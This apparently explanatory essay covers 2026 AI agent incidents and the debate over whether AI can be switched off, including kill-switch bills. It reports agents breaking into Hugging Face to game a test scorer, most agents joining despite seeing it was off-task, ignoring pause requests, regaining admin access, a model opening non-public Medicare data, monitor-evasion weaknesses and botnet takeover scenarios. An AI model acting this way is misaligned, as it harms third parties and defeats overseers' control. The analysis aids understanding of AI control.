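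The attack on Hugging Face ran from a Saturday to a Monday, and the company afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. When its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff instead used an open-weight model, the hardest kind to switch off, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

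### Cases that came to light in later reviews

OpenAI discovered the Medicare case while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face attack. An unreleased model looking for answers during an evaluation had opened non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI says the model accessed no personal health records. OpenAI told the government by writing to a publicly available email address.

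Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), he agreed that the breach might not have been discovered without the company's email. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that emails and text messages later revealed that the government in Canberra had also been slow.

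OpenAI took at least 44 days to notice the Medicare case and another 10 to 40 to tell the government. OpenAI already had the information during the second delay, so the model's capabilities did not cause it. Kwon told the hearing that the company had learned to inform people even when its information is incomplete.

Other cases became public after similar delays. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the AI evaluator Transluce separately reported that agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education site. OpenAI has not confirmed that attempt.

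The incidents involved Anthropic and Google as well as OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests, with the earliest case in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September Google confirmed a case from May. Anthropic disclosed its earliest case at least 91 days after it happened, and Google confirmed its case after at least 93 days. Either company may have known much sooner than it told the public.

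The known cases are probably only part of the total. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company was reviewing tests from as far back as November 2025.

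The recorded delays are shorter on average than the real ones, because an incident that nobody has noticed has no recorded delay. A similar table drawn up on 31 July would have left out the Medicare case, which was already 43 days old, because OpenAI had not yet found it. The record would also omit any AI agent that successfully concealed its conduct.

### What the agents were trying to do

The agents attacked Hugging Face because they were trying to pass their test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages came from that group. Some of the 198 were probably impossible. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up, and they had a universal method within four hours, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

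The agents believed that the automated scorer would reject an answer unless they had obtained it in the intended way, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have submitted theirs days earlier and gained nothing from the attack.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. This undermines the version of the off-switch reply that relies on AI having no urge to dominate, because these agents attacked a company without one. They sought passwords and access as instrumental goals, much as Omohundro had predicted, although their task was only a test.

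The agents put less weight on staying switched on than his chess robot did. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would help the others. No individual agent was trying to survive, but the group was no easier to stop. The work continued after individual runs ended. Some experiments sent information back to the other agents after the volunteer's run was over. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

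Some agents read the messages, called the attack unethical and refused to help, but they were a small minority. Of the 533 agents that had been using the messages for at least four hours, more than 90% joined the attack. Many recognised that it was outside their task and took part anyway. The attack would have continued if people had relied on the agents' own judgement to stop it.

The evidence about the agents' motives is unusually good because the investigators could read the agents' reasoning. But they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. A reader of the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, criticised OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" while taking credit for an independent inquiry. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they stood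 by their conclusions.

### What OpenAI stopped

The second half of Schmidt's question has a more reassuring answer, because OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what its agents had done. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and at first cut off all outbound network access from the research environment where the agents had been running. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on the latest models it intended to release.

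OpenAI paused training again after an agent gained internet access on 20 September. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

None of these accounts describes an agent that prevented people from stopping it. This supports the power version of the reply for closed models that run on their developer's own machines. An unexplained event during the attack also supports it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs ended at once, including those of all the main coordinators investigators had identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, though other agents continued until the next day.

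But finding every copy was harder than it should have been. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything involving the research model and its close relatives was shut down. Six days later, OpenAI found and shut down another version that was getting little use. Even inside one company, with a model that was not hiding, an ordinary oversight was evidently enough to delay meeting the second condition for a successful shutdown, identifying every machine involved.

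The agents were also far from superintelligent. They got in each other's way, ignored requests to pause, and spent days on an attack that could not improve their scores. Most of them had nothing to gain from avoiding a shutdown except finishing a test. Their easy defeat is therefore good evidence about systems that do not resist being switched off, but weak evidence about a system that would. LeCun's experience with early, harmless systems would be weak evidence for the same reason.

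The account of OpenAI's response comes mostly from OpenAI itself, because METR and Redwood's investigation did not cover it. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one people get.

### What stopping cost, and what kept running

Stopping was expensive, but OpenAI could afford it. Experts estimated that the computing for its investigation alone cost between $4 million and $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's wider review of old incidents costs more than $500,000 a day, Information Age reported, which would exceed $180 million over a year. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*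 (2026). A company that wants to keep these costs down has a reason to monitor fewer systems, and the July attack began in an unmonitored test.

The pauses were also partial. OpenAI wrote in September that the first one "did not halt all research". Some work had resumed under stronger controls while the rest remained paused. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, but the company restarted it two days later, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Fortune reported that work on products for customers continued throughout.

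One of the two models that attacked Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol, also remained on sale. OpenAI could reasonably defend this because customers use the model with safeguards that the test lacked. The company found that the normal ChatGPT setup could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI measured it itself, and a lower rate can still produce incidents when many people use a model.

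Nobody therefore tested whether a company would switch off a product that its customers depend on. A research pause delays future income but does not interrupt customers' work, so the pauses of 2026 did not raise the problem of dependence, which the researcher who answered the British Foreign Office expected to arise first. The pauses meaningfully support the restraint version of the reply, because they show that a developer will accept weeks of delay after a serious incident, but they do not show that it would accept much more.

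Publicity may also have contributed to OpenAI's longer pause. In early July, when outsiders knew nothing about the agents' behaviour, OpenAI restarted its tests after two days. It paused some training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face had become news. By then it also understood the danger much better, so the difference does not prove that it needed outside pressure.

The September pause was shorter. Condon reported that OpenAI decided to pause hours after its disclosure on 25 September. But the company told The Tribune's news agency that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That would mean the pause began on 20 September and the public learned of it nearly halfway through. OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

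During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents found new ways to escape their restricted environments and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before it resumed training. OpenAI said the agents had found no trivial way to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

METR and Redwood were less reassuring on 22 October, according to The Straits Times. In a pilot review earlier that year, they had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified the repairs. Training had been running again for three weeks.

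## Huang, Trump and the dispute over shutting AI down, September to December 2026

On 12 September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, so development could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second was that a swarm of agents as badly behaved as the one in July, but more capable, could have caused catastrophic damage. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

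If Amodei was right, the kind of shutdown that worked in July would soon not be enough. OpenAI could stop its agents because they ran on computers it controlled, but it would not control the computers in a botnet, which belong to other people. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with Amodei that the industry should slow down. But within two weeks, President Donald Trump had called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had described the labs' troubles as ordinary engineering problems.

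### How hard a swarm would be to cut off

Several security experts doubted the botnet scenario. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Sabin (2026) quotes Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify, who thought taking over the whole internet nearly impossible because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, pointed out that a traditional botnet costs little to run, while an AI swarm needs models and computing power. If the swarm uses a commercial model, the seller can monitor the activity and cut it off. If it uses an open-weight model, somebody still has to pay for the computing. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

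How short the leash is depends on the size of the swarm. A copy of a trillion-parameter model needs about 16 specialised chips. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, a figure chosen only for illustration, one copy costs

16 × $3 × 24 = $1,152 a day.

Running a thousand copies of the model would cost more than $1 million a day, and somebody would probably question the bill. Running a handful would cost no more than many small companies spend on computing. Those few copies could also direct ordinary malware on a much larger number of hijacked devices, which wouldn't need to run the model. Switching off the copies would leave the malware in place, but nothing would be directing it.

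In Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, imagines an AI that contacts a cloud provider and finds a way to run on hardware its developer does not control. It might pay for the service itself, or the people paying might not know it was there. "They can't unplug you," he said. This directly addresses the argument that people could simply cut the power, but the AI would need money and would have to get past the provider's checks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had judged in February that models could not yet do this reliably.

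Other experts blamed OpenAI, rather than its agents, for the July attack. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the same newspaper that the security of the test environment had been "extremely lax" and that the agents had done what OpenAI trained them to do. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the attack an example of negligence. Better isolation might well have prevented it, but people can be negligent again, and somebody would then have to stop agents that had already escaped.

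Amodei gave few details of how the takeover would happen, as Sabin noted, so his forecast is hard to assess. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel made a smaller, better-supported claim to Sabin, that swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage by compromising a few widely used software providers. A swarm could do this without taking over the rest of the internet.

By then the reply was familiar enough that the American radio host Kim Komando rejected it in the title of an advice article, *“We’ll just unplug it” isn’t a plan* (Komando, 2026).

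### What Huang would shut down

*The New York Times* published a long podcast interview with Huang on 23 September. Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reports that Huang told the host, Ezra Klein, that the July attack had revealed two engineering problems. The first was containment, which required testers to isolate their agents properly. The second was alignment, by which he meant making clear to an agent which means it may not use to achieve its goal. He said that companies should not ship products that were not ready, and that those that shipped unsafe products would face civil and possibly criminal liability. If labs claimed there was no way to contain their experiments, he said, "the answer is that we have to ...".

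Huang also said that AI is software that people have given an objective, and that it has no will, much as Samuel had argued against Wiener in 1960. 董 reports this in *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. On the Chinese technology site Huxiu, 冷眸 (2026) writes in *黄仁勋最新访谈*, an account of the interview, that Huang did not deny the risks but objected to people mystifying them.

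Huang gave the off-switch reply only in part, since most of his remarks do not depend on an off switch. Containment and liability are separate safeguards. His advice not to ship is a version of the reply that relies on developers' restraint, and his denial that AI has a will is a version that relies on AI having no motive. Only his remark about closing labs involves shutting anything down, and it was about organisations, not running machines. He was also saying what should follow if the labs' own warnings were true, which is closer to a demand than to Booch's assurance that "we can always unplug them".

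Closing a lab would be harder than Huang made it sound. A government would have to do it, because a lab that denies having lost control will not close itself. The closure would stop new experiments, but not copies of its models that outsiders had downloaded or stolen, or agents that had already escaped to other computers. The American government also could not close a lab in China. Huang seems to recognise this last difficulty. 冷眸 reports that he wants the two countries to cooperate on safety because an unsafe system in either would harm everyone.

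His advice about products would not have prevented the July attack either. The agents did their damage while OpenAI was still testing the model mainly responsible, before it had to decide whether to release it, so preventing the attack depended on containing the agents during testing.

The decision to release a model matters most for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall them. Huang wants them to exist alongside closed models, and according to 董 he claimed that open-weight models' market share had risen from 20% to 70%. If that is roughly correct, deciding whether to release a model is often the developer's last chance to stop it, and Huang's advice works only if the developer decides correctly the first time.

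Huang's account of alignment has a similar gap. A developer can forbid only the methods it has thought of, and Soares and colleagues had warned in 2015 that a capable agent would look for ways around its penalties. Even an obvious limit may not hold. In July, many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. An agent can do this without having a will, as long as it has an objective and does not reliably follow the rule against it.

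### Competition and commercial interests

Klein doubted that the labs could police themselves. He mentioned a letter in which more than 1,300 lab employees wrote that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. Huang answered that nobody was pushing the labs to ship untested products. OpenAI's pauses partly support him, but they lasted only weeks. The employees were worried about the kind of pressure a company would face if it waited a year while its competitors carried on, when it would risk much more.

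Huang's views on safety work were closer to Amodei's than his tone suggests. Amodei asked companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outsiders confirm that they were, but he did not ask them to halt training. Huang also backed outside safety auditors. He said that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification, or checking that a design works as intended, while most labs put 80% into making their models more capable. He expected the labs to reverse that split, and thought the computing power they used for evaluation could grow tenfold.

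Suppose these shares apply to computing power as well as effort, and a lab now uses 80 units for capability and 20 for evaluation. If evaluation grows tenfold to 200 units and makes up 80% of the total, capability gets the remaining 50. The lab would then use almost 40% less computing to make its models more capable, which would be a considerable slowdown, and it would need two and a half times as much computing overall.

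Huang's preferred remedy would increase Nvidia's sales, since the company would sell many of the extra chips, while a pause in AI development could hurt them badly. The Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says society needs ‘new social norms’* (2026) put Nvidia's market value at about $5 trillion in June, the highest in the world. Huang's commercial interest doesn't make his advice about containment wrong, but it is a reason to look carefully at his claim that the labs can manage the danger without slowing down.

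Huang was equally suspicious of the labs. According to Dina, he said it was new to him that chief executives would want antitrust or product liability rules relaxed so they could slow down. 董 adds that Huang told alarmists not to think for a second that they were doing society a service, and was baffled that companies would call a technology too powerful to control while asking for exemptions.

The request about antitrust law makes sense because competitors that agree to limit what they produce may break that law. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. But he also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and such an agreement could protect the companies already ahead. Amodei may have been sincere about the danger and still proposed something that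 suits Anthropic.

When Klein raised Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance that AI destroys society, Huang called it irresponsible and said it had no basis in science. He recalled that Hinton had once advised people to stop training radiologists, which turned out to be a mistake. That mistake is a fair reason to be wary of Hinton's forecasts, but it has no bearing on whether people could stop a dangerous system, which depends on the system and on who controls the computers it runs on.

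### Trump and the strong president

Huang had told the Associated Press in June that AI needed some regulation and safety standards. Trump, who is close to Huang, was more dismissive. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that on 14 September Trump asked on Truth Social, his social network, when anyone had seen an industry's leaders call for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He also called it a "hoax" that AI will take over and destroy the world. Axios reported that he thought the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

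None of these remarks mentions switching AI off, so they are not examples of the off-switch reply. The remark about a strong president relies on political control, trusting a capable leader to deal with whatever went wrong. Such a leader could help meet one of the six conditions for a successful shutdown, that somebody has the authority and the will to order it. But somebody would first have to tell the president what was happening, and in July OpenAI took nine days to find out that the agents attacking Hugging Face were its own. The safeguard would also last only as long as that president was in office, because it depends on one person's judgement.

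Trump's administration did more to prepare for AI incidents than the word "hoax" suggests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting such incidents. He also said its Accord on Super Intelligence advocated measures similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed, who are outside experts working inside an AI company with the same access as its employees.

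### Bills to require a kill switch

On 23 July, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability in certain emergencies.

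In the Senate, Republican John Kennedy proposed a separate AI Emergency Button Act. On 16 September he asked for unanimous consent to speed it through. A single senator can block such a request, and Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, did so. A third bill, the Frontier Act, would give the commerce secretary power over companies whose conduct posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

| Bill | Who could order a halt | Latest reported step |
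|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Department of Homeland Security | In a House committee on 26 November |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | The company that developed the system | Paul blocked the fast-track request on 16 September |
| Frontier Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict a company's AI development | Trahan outlined changes on 19 November |

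The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* describes Kennedy's attempt as "officially killed", but the Senate could still take up the bill in the usual way, because an objection to unanimous consent blocks only the faster procedure.

Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul thought the requirement too broad and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He did not claim that AI could simply be unplugged. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence and possible safeguards, but Kennedy refused because another study might only cause delay. Paul's concern about the bill's scope was reasonable, since switching off medical software during treatment could hurt people.

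Lieu and Moran's bill is narrower. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers a system only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing and an operator that offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Prescription software would rarely qualify. But if the income test applies to each new model separately, the bill might not cover a model in its first year, when it has no previous year's income. Developers who give open-weight models away might never earn enough from them to be covered, and in any case could not shut down other people's copies.

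The bill would probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the breach. It applies to systems that companies offer to others, and to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents began the attack inside a test, and the company had not released the model mainly responsible. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident, which is longer than the three days the attack lasted.

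The penalties may also be too small to make a company willing to shut its AI down. A company that defied an emergency order would pay up to $20 million a day. According to 董, Huang told Klein that a one-gigawatt data centre rents for $40 billion to $50 billion a year, or roughly $110 million to $137 million a day. A developer that shut down such a site might have to keep paying for idle machines. If it kept them running instead, revenue equal to less than a fifth of the rent would cover the fine. The fine alone would therefore give the developer little reason to obey, though it might still do so for fear of the courts or its customers.

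These bills undercut the claim that people can take shutdown for granted, since nobody needs to order a company to keep an ability it is certain to have and use. The bills do not prove that the ability is missing now, but their sponsors evidently think a developer might build a system it could not stop. Lieu and Moran also provide for a developer that could stop its system but chose not to. Kennedy would leave the decision to shut down to the company, which would be the first to lose money from it.

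The sponsors have good reason to want a switch even if it might fail against a superintelligence. Kennedy warned that self-improving AI could, at worst, escape effective human control, but he still wanted "basically an emergency shut-off", according to The New York Sun. Many emergencies would involve weaker systems, and OpenAI's agents did not prevent anyone from stopping them. With such systems, a tested shutdown procedure and a clear rule about who may order a shutdown could save hours or days.

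As of 26 November, the Lieu–Moran bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had elected caucus chair eight days earlier, said it could pass in the lame duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress in January. If it does not, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Amodei focused more on preventing the emergency. In November he proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. He still called stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but that promise, like Huang's advice not to ship, depends on a company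 recognising the danger in its own work.
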